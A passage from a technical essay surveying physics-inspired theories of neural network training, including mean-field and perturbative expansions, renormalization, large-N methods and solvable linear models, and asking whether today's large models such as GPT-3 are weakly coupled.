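In the middle phase, e falls just fast enough to keep the two states equally likely, much as droplets and vapor coexist while a gas condenses.

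This is a serious problem for a theory that starts from the lazy solution and adds corrections. For small Φ, the cost is almost exactly pΦ however close the transition is, so an expansion around Φ = 0 does not show that another state is about to replace the lazy one. An overseer relying on this expansion could calculate several terms, find them all tiny, and still miss the change.

The experimental support is less complete than the theory. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues compare their solution with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov, in which the trained weights also formed waves. They tested the theory directly on a different task, training an ensemble of 200 networks to learn u − 0.3(u³ − 3u), where u is a weighted sum of 150 inputs. With 3,000 examples, the networks began to learn the cubic part at a noise level of about 0.18, and the change became sharper in larger systems,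 in line with the theory. They estimate that a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples. The linear part makes the direction of u learnable early, as in a staircase function.

Vaintrob and Greenspan call the modular-addition result a complete explanation, verified to extremely high precision, and credit it with predicting how much of the data a network needs before it generalizes. The claim about data overstates the result, because the main calculation trains on every pair and varies the noise instead of the amount of data. Researchers also dispute whether grokking in general is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that sudden, delayed generalization does not by itself establish the kind of transition, and cites a rival account in which the network relaxes slowly, like glass, with no phase transition.

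### Whether infinite width changes what a network can learn

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that, in one broad sense, infinitely wide networks learn the same things as finite ones. If they didn't, even a solved theory of the infinite case would be of little use.

Their proof measures how hard a target is by how unlikely a random network is to compute it. The probability that a network of width n with random weights comes within a given error of the target shrinks roughly as e^(−ns), where the rate s, which they call the reduced entropy, depends on the target and the type of network but not on the width. If s is 5, for example, the probability is about e^(−500) at width 100 and e^(−5,000) at width 1,000.

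Suppose the target depends on d inputs that are each +1 or −1. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. The theorem states that these four conditions are equivalent:

- An infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it accurately.
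- The reduced entropy s is polynomial.

Vaintrob and Hänni turn a small network into a wide one by replacing each neuron with many near-copies and rescaling the weights. The wide network computes almost the same function, and its cost per neuron depends only on the size of the small network. To reduce an infinite network to a small one, they sample polynomially many neurons from it, keep the few directions in which the data has shaped those neurons, and fill the rest with fresh random noise. The small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every input, not just on average.

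For Bayesian learning, the mean-field limit preserves abilities that the kernel limit loses. For example, small networks can compute parities that kernel methods cannot learn from polynomially many examples.

The theorem covers only Bayesian learning. It describes what the data and the architecture allow, and a developer's training method may fall far short of that. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that ordinary training finds the networks in their theorem, and the parity example suggests that it often would not. A small network can compute a parity of 50 out of 100 inputs, so a Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples. Under the rule that Abbe and colleagues conjectured, gradient descent would need about 100⁴⁹.

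The theorem also requires a bounded nonlinear function, which excludes ReLU, and inputs drawn uniformly from all combinations of +1 and −1. Its biggest practical weakness is depth, because the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to the number of layers L. A polynomial bound can therefore still be impossibly large for a deep network. If a bound were d^(2L) with d = 100, for instance, it would be 10⁸ for two layers and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

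### The Discretization Hypothesis

Much work on infinite networks assumes that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They compare it to solving an equation for a continuous process on a grid of points, where a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes more work. Likewise, a finite network should typically perform worse than an infinite one but need less data, time, memory and computation.

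If this is right, a developer would not have to choose between a more capable network and one that theory describes well. Unlike Roberts and Yaida's formula, mean-field theory is most accurate for very wide muP networks, which under the hypothesis also perform best.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They say a general benefit of finite size would refute it if developers could not get that benefit any other way. Roberts and Yaida's nonzero optimal ratio is not such a benefit, because developers can get the same feature learning at any width by using muP.

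The main evidence comes from training networks of different widths and checking whether they behave alike. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, did this with muP networks on three tasks:

| Training data | Width at which networks behave nearly alike | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | about 128 | one pass |
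| ImageNet (photographs) | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia text) | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are realistic and well below that of GPT-3. Besides having similar losses, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same outputs on individual test inputs, and their internal kernels and attention matrices (which record how strongly a language model links each word to the others) also converged. Networks in the NTK parameterization did not show this consistency.

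On the harder tasks, narrower networks diverged from wider ones during training, though wider networks behaved alike for longer. Part of the gap came from random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Vyas and colleagues removed this variation by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. Narrowness therefore hurt performance beyond adding noise, as the hypothesis predicts.

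Results were less consistent when training repeated data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss did not converge even at the largest widths, and they report that overfitting can stop wider networks from performing better. This might count against the hypothesis, but only if a developer could not match the narrower network's performance with a wide one, for example by stopping training earlier.

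How well the infinite-width limit describes real networks also depends on the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also found consistent loss curves in muP, with wider networks always doing better at a fixed base learning rate. But for some newer optimizers, the limit did not capture how networks of realistic width behave. In the limit, the gradient has only a few large components in the coordinates these optimizers use, while in real networks trained with large batches it has many. This mismatch disrupted the transfer of learning rates across widths, though two changes to the optimizers mostly fixed the problem.

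A network can also be taken to infinite size in more than one way. Simon and colleagues note that a residual network of depth L has one stable limit if each layer's contribution shrinks as 1/L, and another if it shrinks as 1/√L. In transformers the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions, and theorists do not yet know which matters more. Taking width to infinity with a fixed amount of data is also questionable, because the network can then fit its data perfectly, which makes it unsuitable for studying how performance depends on model size. A theory of scaling will probably need width and data to grow together.

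### A limit that theorists can describe but not yet solve

A defender of weak coupling can accept the Discretization Hypothesis and still object that strongly coupled networks have not been solved, even if they are solvable in principle. Vyas and colleagues used the widest network they could train in place of the infinite-width limit, which they did not calculate. Their results suggest that a limit exists and that practical networks approach it, but they don't establish what it is.

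Theorists have solved the equations only for small or special problems. Bordelon and Pehlevan's nonlinear test used ten images. Rubin and colleagues relied on symmetries that reduced the problem to one or two unknowns, and nobody knows of a comparable symmetry in ordinary text. Vaintrob and Greenspan themselves expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. They mainly want it to supply simplified models that researchers can compare with parts of a real network, which is a more modest goal than calculating what the whole network will do.

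But the objection also applies to weakly coupled networks, though less severely. The corrected kernel formula needs tables covering groups of four training examples. With a million examples, such a table would have 10²⁴ entries, so nobody could compute the formula in full for a language model, even one deliberately kept weakly coupled. Its advantages are that more training steps don't require more computation and that theorists know the order of the terms they leave out.

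The consistency results offer a way to use the mean-field limit without solving it. If networks of width 2,000 and 4,000 give nearly the same output on an input, a developer has some reason to expect a similar output at width 8,000, and the difference between the two smaller networks roughly indicates the error. This would predict individual outputs, which a well-chosen learning rate does not. But because the method extrapolates from experiments, a developer could not use it to explain an output or predict how different training data would change it. It is also least reliable late in training on hard tasks such as language modeling, where the outputs of networks of different widths diverge.

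## Other physics methods for strong coupling and how far they carry over

Mean-field theory is one of several methods that physicists use when a coupling is too large for a series of corrections to work. If another method could handle a large muP network, developers would have less reason to accept a weaker model in order to get a solvable one. Yaida compares networks with nature, where the theory of electrons and light is weakly coupled and the theory of quarks is strongly coupled. Physicists have still learned a lot about quarks, partly because they could rely on things that networks lack.

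### Renormalization

Renormalization tracks how the description of a system changes as a physicist averages away fine detail. The one-dimensional Ising model, a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down, is a simple case. Let K measure how strongly neighboring magnets tend to agree. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a row of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

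Starting from K = 1, three rounds of averaging give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. The remaining magnets were originally eight places apart, so the low final value means that magnets at that distance hardly influence each other. K = 0 is a fixed point, where further averaging changes nothing. The calculation is exact even when K is large.

Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows during this procedure and irrelevant if it shrinks. Engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because almost all atomic detail is irrelevant at the scale of a bridge.

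The procedure needs a ranking of details from fine to coarse. Distance provides this ranking for a row of magnets, but a network's inputs may have no natural distance between them. *Renormalization Roadmap* (2025), a research program by Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira, treats the choice of scale as a central open problem. Candidates include the resolution of the data, the learning rate, and depth, since each layer may summarize the one before. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, have a scale built in.

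The program distinguishes implicit renormalization, in which a network builds up a structured representation of its data as it learns or processes an input, from explicit renormalization, in which a researcher removes detail from that representation until people can understand it. Greenspan and colleagues hope that explicit renormalization can retrace the implicit kind closely enough to make interpretations reliable, but they don't know whether a concept like deception would appear at any scale. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) is motivated by a related hope.

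They also point out that physical theories often apply at scales many orders of magnitude apart, so the details of one barely affect the next. Networks have no such gaps, so an averaged description of a network might leave out details that still affect its behavior.

Ordinary renormalization often assumes weak interactions, but a nonperturbative form based on the Wetterich–Morris equation does not. In *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, Erbin, Lahoche and Ousmane Samary applied this form to the statistics of networks with random weights. Physicists usually know the fine-grained theory and calculate the coarse one from it. Erbin and his coauthors knew only the correlations between a network's outputs on pairs of inputs, which belong to the coarse description, so they had to set up the problem differently.

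Their main result is that changing the spread of the weights amounts to moving along a renormalization flow from one network to another. They focused on kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, which assumes the missing notion of distance. Their numerical results are preliminary, and a theory of random weights does not describe how training changes them.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, do include training. They rank details by how hard they are to learn. Number the principal components of the kernel, or modes, from the easiest to learn to the hardest. In many real datasets the strength λₖ of mode k falls off as a power of k. After training on P examples with noise level κ, a lazy network has learned this fraction of mode k:

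λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

If λₖ = 1/k², κ = 1 and P = 10,000, the network has learned 99% of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 1% of mode 1,000. The modes far beyond 100 are the fine detail, which the physicists average out, starting with the modes that are hardest to learn.

They then add an interaction, which could come from finite width or a different loss function. This interaction links every mode to every other, whereas each magnet in the row interacts only with its neighbors. The interaction therefore has no definite growth rate, and they can only give a range, called a scaling interval. For one choice of data and target, removing the hardest 90% of modes multiplies the interaction's leading effects by 25 to 250.

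With more data, the network can learn more modes, so fewer remain to average away and the interaction grows less. Networks in this class therefore behave more like the free theory as the dataset gets larger. If the same were true of large muP networks, enough data would make them solvable. But the calculation assumes a weak initial interaction, so it doesn't establish this for networks that start out strongly coupled.

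*Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (Gong and Xia, 2026) proves that when a fully connected network trained on simple data reaches its optimum, the numbers describing its final features exactly equal the fixed points that renormalization gives for that data. Gong and Xia had previously proved this for the row of magnets, and the new proof covers a family of continuous distributions. They conclude that training on such data is equivalent to renormalization.

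Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues are more cautious in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026). They treat infinite width as a fixed point and ask which finite-width effects are relevant there, but they stress that gradient descent and renormalization are different processes. The two positions are compatible because Gong and Xia compare only the end points of these processes. Their comparison also covers only data with a known distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary text.

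*Renormalization Redux*, a post from the same line of work as the roadmap, cites some experimental support on an easy task. In experiments by Berman and colleagues on handwritten digits, their renormalized description predicted a network's behavior significantly better than the infinite-width kernel did. According to the post, this probably won't extend far beyond digits, which kernel methods already learn well.

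### The large-N expansion

A system with many similar components can be solvable even when their combined interaction is strong. Gerard 't Hooft applied this idea to the theory of quarks by supposing that each quark comes in N varieties instead of three. As N grows, the strength of each interaction, g², shrinks so that g²N, now called the 't Hooft coupling, stays fixed. With N = 100 and g² = 0.02, for example, each interaction is weak but their combined strength is 2. Corrections to the large-N limit come in powers of 1/N, and each includes the effects of the 't Hooft coupling to all orders.

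In *The edge of chaos*, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) found a close parallel in random networks. The width plays the role of N, and the variance of the initial weights plays the role of the 't Hooft coupling. Individual weights shrink as the network widens, but their combined effect on a neuron does not. The expansion parameter is depth divided by width, as in Roberts and Yaida's theory.

Their first correction remains even at infinite width. In a linear network, it multiplies the slowest-varying part of the correlation between layers by

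1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1/(1 − x)

where x is the weight variance divided by its critical value. The factor is 2 at x = 0.5 and 10 at x = 0.9, and at x = 1 the sum becomes infinite. But x = 1 is the setting at which signals travel farthest through the layers, so developers of deep networks want to start near it. The expansion fails just where they need it.

The theoretical value of that critical point also differs from the experimental one. For one type of network, an infinite-width calculation gives a critical weight variance of about 1.76, but in networks of width 784 it seems to be about 1.55. Grosvenor and Jefferson hoped finite-width corrections would explain the difference, but the corrections they calculated did not move the critical point. They suspect this is because they used a weak-coupling method. They left experimental tests to later work, and their theory does not cover training.

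The stronger evidence for large-N methods is the success of mean-field theory, which does cover training.

### Changing the basic variables

The two joined springs are easy to solve if we track the average of the weights' positions and the difference between them, instead of each weight separately. These two quantities oscillate independently at any coupling g, the average at the uncoupled frequency and the difference at √(1+2g) times that frequency. The problem at g = 2 was strongly coupled only because we described it one weight at a time.

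Physicists do something similar with quarks. At low energies, quarks interact so strongly that they stay bound inside larger particles called hadrons, such as protons and neutrons. Nuclear physicists can therefore treat protons and neutrons as the basic objects. They knew about both from experiments long before anyone proposed quarks, so nobody had to derive them from the underlying theory. The choice of basic objects also depends on conditions. In a hot state called the quark–gluon plasma, quarks are no longer bound inside hadrons but still interact strongly.

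For networks, Greenspan and colleagues suggest treating features or circuits as the basic objects. A feature is a pattern of hidden activity that represents something in the data, and a circuit is a group of connected features that performs part of a computation. One way to look for features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues see sparse autoencoders as an early attempt at explicit renormalization.

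Features could play the role of hadrons only if they interacted weakly enough for a theorist to calculate with a few at a time. Researchers train sparse autoencoders to give short, accurate descriptions, which doesn't guarantee that the features interact weakly. The waves in the theory of modular addition are a successful change of variables, but theorists could use the symmetry of that task to find them.

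A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* raised a related doubt. Given chemical measurements from every point in a tiger, field theory might recover the animal's overall thermodynamics, but the commenter asked whether it would also find the cells and tissues. A co-author of the post replied with the example of a metal. Physicists describe vibrations of its regular lattice as new particles called phonons. When they study a place near some impurities, they treat the closest impurities individually and the distant ones as noise.

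A network's behavior on a given input might likewise come from a few specific circuits plus a statistical background from all the others. The author cautioned against thinking of AI systems as a whole as close to the free theory. The analogy suggests a way to combine circuits with statistics, but nobody has yet shown that the rest of a large model is as regular as a metal lattice.

### Instantons and symmetry breaking

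Some effects never appear in a series of corrections, however many terms we calculate. The function e^(−1/g) is about 0.00005 at g = 0.1 and 0.14 at g = 0.5, but every term in its expansion around g = 0 is zero. Instantons, which describe rare jumps between states of a system, have effects of this kind. An expansion around the original state can also miss symmetry breaking. The equations for a magnet are the same in every direction, but the magnet settles into one direction as it cools. Calculating either effect requires knowing what the other state looks like and how hard it is to reach.

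In a network, the other state could be one in which some neurons specialize, each responding to a particular feature, while the rest stay close to random. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, estimate how many training examples this requires. Like Vaintrob and Hänni, they start from the probability that a random network already matches the target. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the negative logarithm of that probability. Calculating the probability exactly is usually too hard, so they compare several simple patterns and predict that the one that needs the fewest examples will appear.

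For example, take a network with two hidden layers whose target is a cubic function of one weighted sum of 100 inputs. If both layers stay lazy, the cost is about 100³, or a million. Now suppose M of the 10,000 neurons in the second hidden layer specialize in the weighted sum. Ignoring constant factors, the cost has two parts:

| Specialized neurons M | Cost of specializing (100M) | Cost of producing the output (10,000/M) | Total |
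|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |

Ten specialized neurons are the cheapest choice, at a five-hundredth of the lazy cost.

In another pattern, neurons in the first hidden layer specialize, and every neuron in the second layer shifts slightly toward the target. The penalty for this pattern grows with the width of the first layer. In this example, it is lower than the other pattern's penalty until the first layer has about 1,000 neurons. Widening the first layer should therefore move the specialization into the second, and Rubin and colleagues observed such a switch in trained networks. For a small attention model, they predicted that quadrupling the length of the input would double the number of examples needed, and experiments confirmed this.

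The method can predict which mechanism appears and roughly how much data it takes, but not what the trained network will output on a particular input. Its rules for how features pass from layer to layer are heuristics, and it does not yet handle many features sharing the same neurons. For anyone interested in muP, a serious gap is that the bound can become uninformative under mean-field scaling, because a network may fit its training examples without learning the target.

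Predicting when specialization starts may not be enough either. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes the start as symmetry breaking, in which the task pulls neurons out of their initially symmetric distribution. After this transition, however, the error of a real network with one hidden layer fell much faster than the model predicted. The model leaves out a feedback effect in which neurons that begin to align with the target receive larger updates, which align them further. An overseer using such a model could correctly predict when an ability will emerge but badly underestimate how fast it will improve.

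### Exactly solvable models

Physicists get much of their intuition from the few systems they can solve completely, such as the hydrogen atom. The best-known counterpart among networks is the deep linear network, which is an ordinary network without the nonlinear function:

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

Its output is linear in the input x. Training is still nonlinear, because the weights in different layers multiply each other.

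Simon and colleagues credit the classic solution to Saxe and colleagues in 2014. If the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal size, and the initial weights line up with the task, training splits into independent parts. Take a network with one hidden layer and equally strong weights in its two layers. Let s be the correct strength of one part of the task and a the strength that the network has learned so far. With time measured in units that absorb the learning rate,

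da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and the solution, starting from a₀, is

a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

Suppose a₀ is 0.001 and the task has two parts, with strengths of 2 and 0.5. At time 1.9, the network has learned half of the stronger part but only about 1% of the weaker one. It has learned half of the weaker part by time 6.2. The loss therefore falls in two steps with a plateau between them.

This network is far from the kernel regime. The NTK for each part is 2a, so for the stronger part it grows from 0.002 to 4, a factor of 2,000. If the NTK had stayed at 0.002, the network would have learned both parts at the same relative pace, reaching the halfway point at about time 350. The exact solution still works here, though adding a few corrections to a frozen kernel would fail.

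According to Simon and colleagues, deep linear networks also reproduce sudden transitions, oscillations at high learning rates and a strong dependence on the initial weights. They learn the strongest parts first, which resembles how nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

Adding layers to a linear network changes how it learns but not which functions it can represent, so a deep linear network still misses everything that depends on nonlinear combinations of inputs. On the four-term staircase from Abbe and colleagues' work, the best linear function captures only the first term, which explains a quarter of the target's variance. A deep linear network also can't represent the rule "answer yes if exactly one of two conditions holds".

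Even this simple model needs assumptions to make it tractable. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on feature learning, analyzes a linear network with four hidden layers by assuming that training changes the scale of every layer equally, which reduces four unknowns to one. Solutions in which the layers differ are possible in principle but turn out to be less probable. Real networks seldom have such a symmetry.

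Theorists have also solved some nonlinear models, including simplified versions of attention and networks whose neurons square their inputs. Simon and colleagues note that each captures only part of nonlinear learning and that no general framework connects them.

### Direct simulation

When physicists cannot solve the theory of quarks, they simulate it on a computer. They replace continuous space with a grid, run the simulation at several grid spacings and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. The method requires exact equations and a theory of how the results depend on the spacing.

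The closest counterpart in deep learning is to train smaller copies of a network. Training the full network would simulate it exactly, but the developer wants to know something about the result beforehand. A parameterization such as muP plays the role of the theory of spacing. It lets learning rates, and on some tasks even outputs, carry over from small networks to large ones.

A small copy can also use less data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest that a system with few examples and one with many will have similar statistics if both lie on the same renormalization flow. A developer could then use the flow to work out how to adjust the other settings when shrinking the dataset. So far, the idea applies only to the weakly nonlinear networks in their theory.

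Small copies are misleading if the mechanism changes with size. In the example with 100 inputs, a developer who tested first layers of 200, 400 and 800 neurons would see specialization in the first layer every time. With a first layer of 5,000, specialization should appear in the second layer instead. The test results might form a smooth curve that doesn't reveal the switch. Theory can help by predicting where such switches occur, so that developers can test on both sides of them.

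### Resummation, strong-coupling expansion and duality

Resummation extracts a useful answer from a series that doesn't settle down. At g = 2, the first five terms for the joined springs added up to −5, although the true answer is about 2.236. The same five terms also determine a fraction,

(1 + 5g/2 + 5g²/4) / (1 + 3g/2 + g²/4)

whose expansion agrees with the series up to g⁴. At g = 2 it gives 11/5, or 2.2, which is within 2% of the truth.

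Roberts and Yaida calculated only the leading correction for trained networks, which isn't enough to extend their expansion to strong coupling this way. With only the terms 1 + g, for example, the simplest such fraction is 1/(1 − g), which gives −1 at g = 2. Grosvenor and Jefferson sum infinite families of terms for random networks, but those sums converge only at weak coupling.

A strong-coupling expansion starts from the opposite extreme, where g is infinite, and adds corrections in powers of 1/g. For the springs,

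√(1+2g) = √(2g) × (1 + 1/(4g) − 1/(32g²) + …)

At g = 2 these three terms give 2.234, which is nearly exact. The method requires a solvable starting point at infinite coupling. For networks, one candidate might be training from extremely small initial weights, where networks often learn one part of a task at a time, as in the linear example. Nobody has built such an expansion for a realistic network.

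A duality is a pair of descriptions of the same system, in which one is strongly coupled when the other is weakly coupled. In the classic example, a square grid of magnets with coupling K has a dual grid with coupling K*, where sinh(2K) × sinh(2K*) = 1. If K is 1, K* is about 0.14, so a physicist can calculate in the weakly coupled description and translate the answer back. Some strongly coupled theories resembling the theory of quarks also have an equivalent description in terms of gravity.

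Yaida mentions a strong-coupling expansion and a duality as possible approaches to muP but calls these ideas highly speculative, and neither is a reason to expect a solution soon. A duality could also complicate oversight. Greenspan and colleagues point out that averaging over neighbors in one description of the magnets becomes a nonlocal operation in the other, so a simple calculation in the dual description might not translate into a simple account of the network.

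### What physicists have and network theorists lack

Symmetry simplifies many of the physics problems above. Neurons in a layer start out interchangeable, but the components of an input usually are not, and Erbin and colleagues suggest a more complicated kind of field theory for such data. Locality is also missing, since any part of an input may matter in combination with any other.

Physicists can often write down a system's Hamiltonian, the formula for its energy, which determines how the system behaves. The closest equivalent in a network is the loss, and developers know its formula exactly. But the loss also depends on the data, and Simon and colleagues note that researchers have not yet found a simple way to describe data distributions.

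Many physical theories also rely on equilibrium, a settled state that experimenters can reach repeatedly. Peraza Coppola et al. and Rubin et al. assume that training with added noise has run long enough to reach equilibrium. Rubin et al. acknowledge that this can be slow and that predicting the early stages would be valuable. If a developer stops training sooner, the network may depend on its whole training history.

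Unlike physicists, who cannot track every particle in a piece of metal, network theorists can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, and repeat a run with a single change. They could therefore test directly whether candidate features interact weakly, and measure quantities they cannot derive. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty with networks to complexity rather than opacity, since access to billions of weights does not by itself reveal which combinations of them matter.

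| Method | What it requires | Evidence in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalization | A ranking of details from fine to coarse | Results for random or weakly nonlinear networks and for simple data |
| Large-N expansion | Many similar components | Corrections for random networks at weak coupling; mean-field theory for training |
| New basic variables | Objects that interact weakly | Waves in modular addition; no general method |
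| Instantons and symmetry breaking | A known alternative state and its cost | Scaling predictions confirmed in small networks |
| Exactly solvable models | Simplified data and architecture | Exact solutions for deep linear networks and a few nonlinear models |
| Direct simulation | A rule relating small systems to large ones | Learning rates transfer; outputs agree across widths on some tasks |
| Resummation | Several correction terms | Sums for random networks at weak coupling; none for trained ones |
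| Strong-coupling expansion | A solvable case at infinite coupling | None for realistic networks |
| Duality | A second, weakly coupled description | None |

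## Whether today's large models are already weakly coupled

Roberts and Yaida cited the aspect ratio as evidence for the weak claim, that good networks are already in the solvable regime. In the comments on jylin04's summary, they inferred from ratios of at most 0.1 that the leading corrections would be "fairly accurate" for practical networks. This inference requires that the aspect ratio be the only number that has to be small.

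### The shape of GPT-3

GPT-3, the largest model they named, dates from 2020. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n is 0.0078. The figure depends on what counts as a layer, because each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a perceptron block. Counting the 192 blocks separately doubles the ratio to 0.016, which is still far below 0.1.

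One old model can't represent all the current ones, but a newer model would need an unusual shape for its depth-to-width ratio to exceed 0.1. With 100 layers, it would have to be narrower than 1,000 neurons. Grosvenor and Jefferson, who developed their theory separately, also describe a depth well below the width as normal in practice. Judging by shape alone, Roberts and Yaida are probably right.

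But a model's coupling depends on its parameterization as well as its shape. GPT-3's shape gives weak coupling in the NTK parameterization but strong coupling in muP, according to Yaida's formula.

### Which parameterization developers use

Roberts and Yaida said that common practice was close to the NTK parameterization, but Yaida wrote in the same year that practitioners did not systematically follow either that or muP. *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (Dinan, Yaida and Zhang, 2023) gives an example from Meta, a standard recipe that initializes every weight matrix at a typical size of 0.02 and uses one learning rate for all of them, without adjusting the initial size or the learning rate for width.

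They compared this recipe with an NTK-style one on BART-large, a language model of width n = 1,024. The best learning rate was 0.001 for the standard recipe and 32.768 for the NTK one, but the NTK recipe multiplies the rate for the hidden weights by 1/n^(3/2), or 1/32,768, which also gives 0.001. Both recipes started those weights at 0.02, so the hidden layers had identical settings. The two models differed only in how they treated the word and position embeddings and the output.

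A parameterization only governs how settings change with model size, so a developer's choice of one is weak evidence of how strongly coupled a particular model is. Two developers could use different parameterizations and train nearly the same network. Determining whether a given model is weakly coupled requires examining how it trains.

### Training data relative to width

Roberts and Yaida's calculations keep the training set fixed while the network grows. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) points out that analyses based on L/n, including Roberts and Yaida's, cover only datasets much smaller than both the network's depth and its width. Language models are trained on datasets far larger than either.

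To see what more data does, Hanin and Zlokapa exactly solved a network without nonlinear functions, using Bayesian learning that fits all P training examples perfectly. Multiplying L random matrices of width n suppresses most directions in the signal and leaves roughly n/L of them. We can think of n/L as the network's freedom before it sees any data. Dividing the number of examples by this freedom gives what they call the effective depth after training:

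LP/n = depth × data / width

Training a deep linear network changes the scale of its predictions even for inputs at right angles to all the training inputs, whereas in a kernel method training has no effect on those predictions. Hanin and Zlokapa find that when the depth L and the number of training examples P are both large but much smaller than the width n, the distribution of trained networks depends on these three quantities only through LP/n.

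The table shows how effective depth changes with data for a network with 100 layers of width 10,000 (L/n = 0.01). It also includes a model with GPT-3's shape trained on a trillion tokens. Simon and colleagues describe modern systems as training on trillions.

| Network | Training data P | L/n | P/n | LP/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, width 10,000 | 10 examples | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 layers, width 10,000 | 1,000 examples | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
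| GPT-3's shape | 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | 81 million | 7.8 billion |

The second row is already a problem for the weak claim. Its aspect ratio is easily small enough for Roberts and Yaida's theory, and each layer has ten neurons per training example, yet the effective depth is 10.

The last row is only an illustration, because the theorem requires fewer examples than input dimensions and does not cover nonlinear networks. Neighboring tokens in a text also aren't independent examples, but even if a thousand tokens counted as one example, LP/n would be about 8 million.

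The linear network can still be solved when its effective depth is large. Hanin and Zlokapa's formulas hold at every effective depth, and as LP/n grows the predictions approach a simple bell curve. So strong dependence on data can be compatible with an exact theory, but not with assuming that corrections are small because L/n is small.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem experimentally in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*. They trained ReLU networks of depth 3 to fit polynomials, using 20 random training sets and 20 initializations at each setting. They then measured how many training examples it took for variation between initializations to account for half of the test error. That number grew only as the square root of the width. Ignoring constants, it would be about 32 examples at width 1,000 and 111 at GPT-3's width.

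Their explanation is that the error of an infinitely wide network on this task falls as 1/P², while the kernel's variance between seeds is about 1/n. The two are equal when P is about √n. A correction of one part in a thousand is small compared with the output, but it matters a lot once the remaining error is just as small.

The square root is specific to this task. If the error fell as 1/√P instead, the same reasoning would put the crossover near n², which is 150 million examples at GPT-3's width, much later but still far short of a trillion tokens. Atanasov and colleagues also found that feature learning delays the crossover, and that averaging the outputs of 20 networks removes much of the extra error. Finite width therefore harms a rich network less than a lazy one, which is a problem for anyone who recommends weak coupling for its predictability.

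More data also moves the kernel further. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on growing amounts of image data and tracked the trace of its NTK, a measure of the kernel's overall size. The trace started at about the same value each time, but it grew more for each proportional drop in training loss when there was more data.

### The narrow width of attention heads

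A transformer's attention blocks divide their work among heads. Each head handles only a slice of the signal, so it is narrower than the full model. GPT-3 splits its width among 96 heads, which leaves 128 channels per head.

An attention head computes a score for how much one position in the text should attend to another. It computes a query for the first position and a key for the second, each a list of C numbers, then multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by √C. Dinan and colleagues show that at initialization these scores follow a bell curve, with corrections of order 1/C rather than 1/n, where n is the width. At C = 128, the corrections are about a hundred times larger than they would be at order 1/n.

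That is still small for a single layer. If the entries of the query and the key are independent and normally distributed, the average fourth power of the score exceeds its value for a normal distribution by 2/C, or about 1.6%. But there are 96 such layers, and if the corrections added up with depth, as they do in a plain perceptron, they would be of order L/C = 96/128 = 0.75.

They may not add up that way. Residual connections and normalization make signals in a transformer grow only linearly with depth, and Dinan and colleagues rely on this to rule out exploding signals. They leave out the finite-width analysis that would settle the matter, saying it would have made their paper four times as long. Their paper therefore does not establish L/n as the expansion parameter for transformers, even before training begins.

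Dividing by √C is right when queries and keys are unrelated, because 128 products with random signs add up to about 11. If training aligns the queries and keys, the products all have the same sign and add up to about 128, so the score is about 11 times larger than the analysis at initialization predicts. muP divides by C instead of √C for this reason. Dinan and colleagues call this argument heuristic, but attention is useful only if some queries and keys become related.

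### Learning rates at the edge of stability

Roberts and Yaida's formula also requires a learning rate low enough for the errors to decay, and the limit depends on the curvature of the loss. Along a direction in which the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the factor is −0.9, so w changes sign at each step but shrinks. With λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, so w grows in size instead. The boundary is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here.

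The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature in any direction. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness usually climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. In this regime, which they called the edge of stability, the loss keeps falling, though not at every step.

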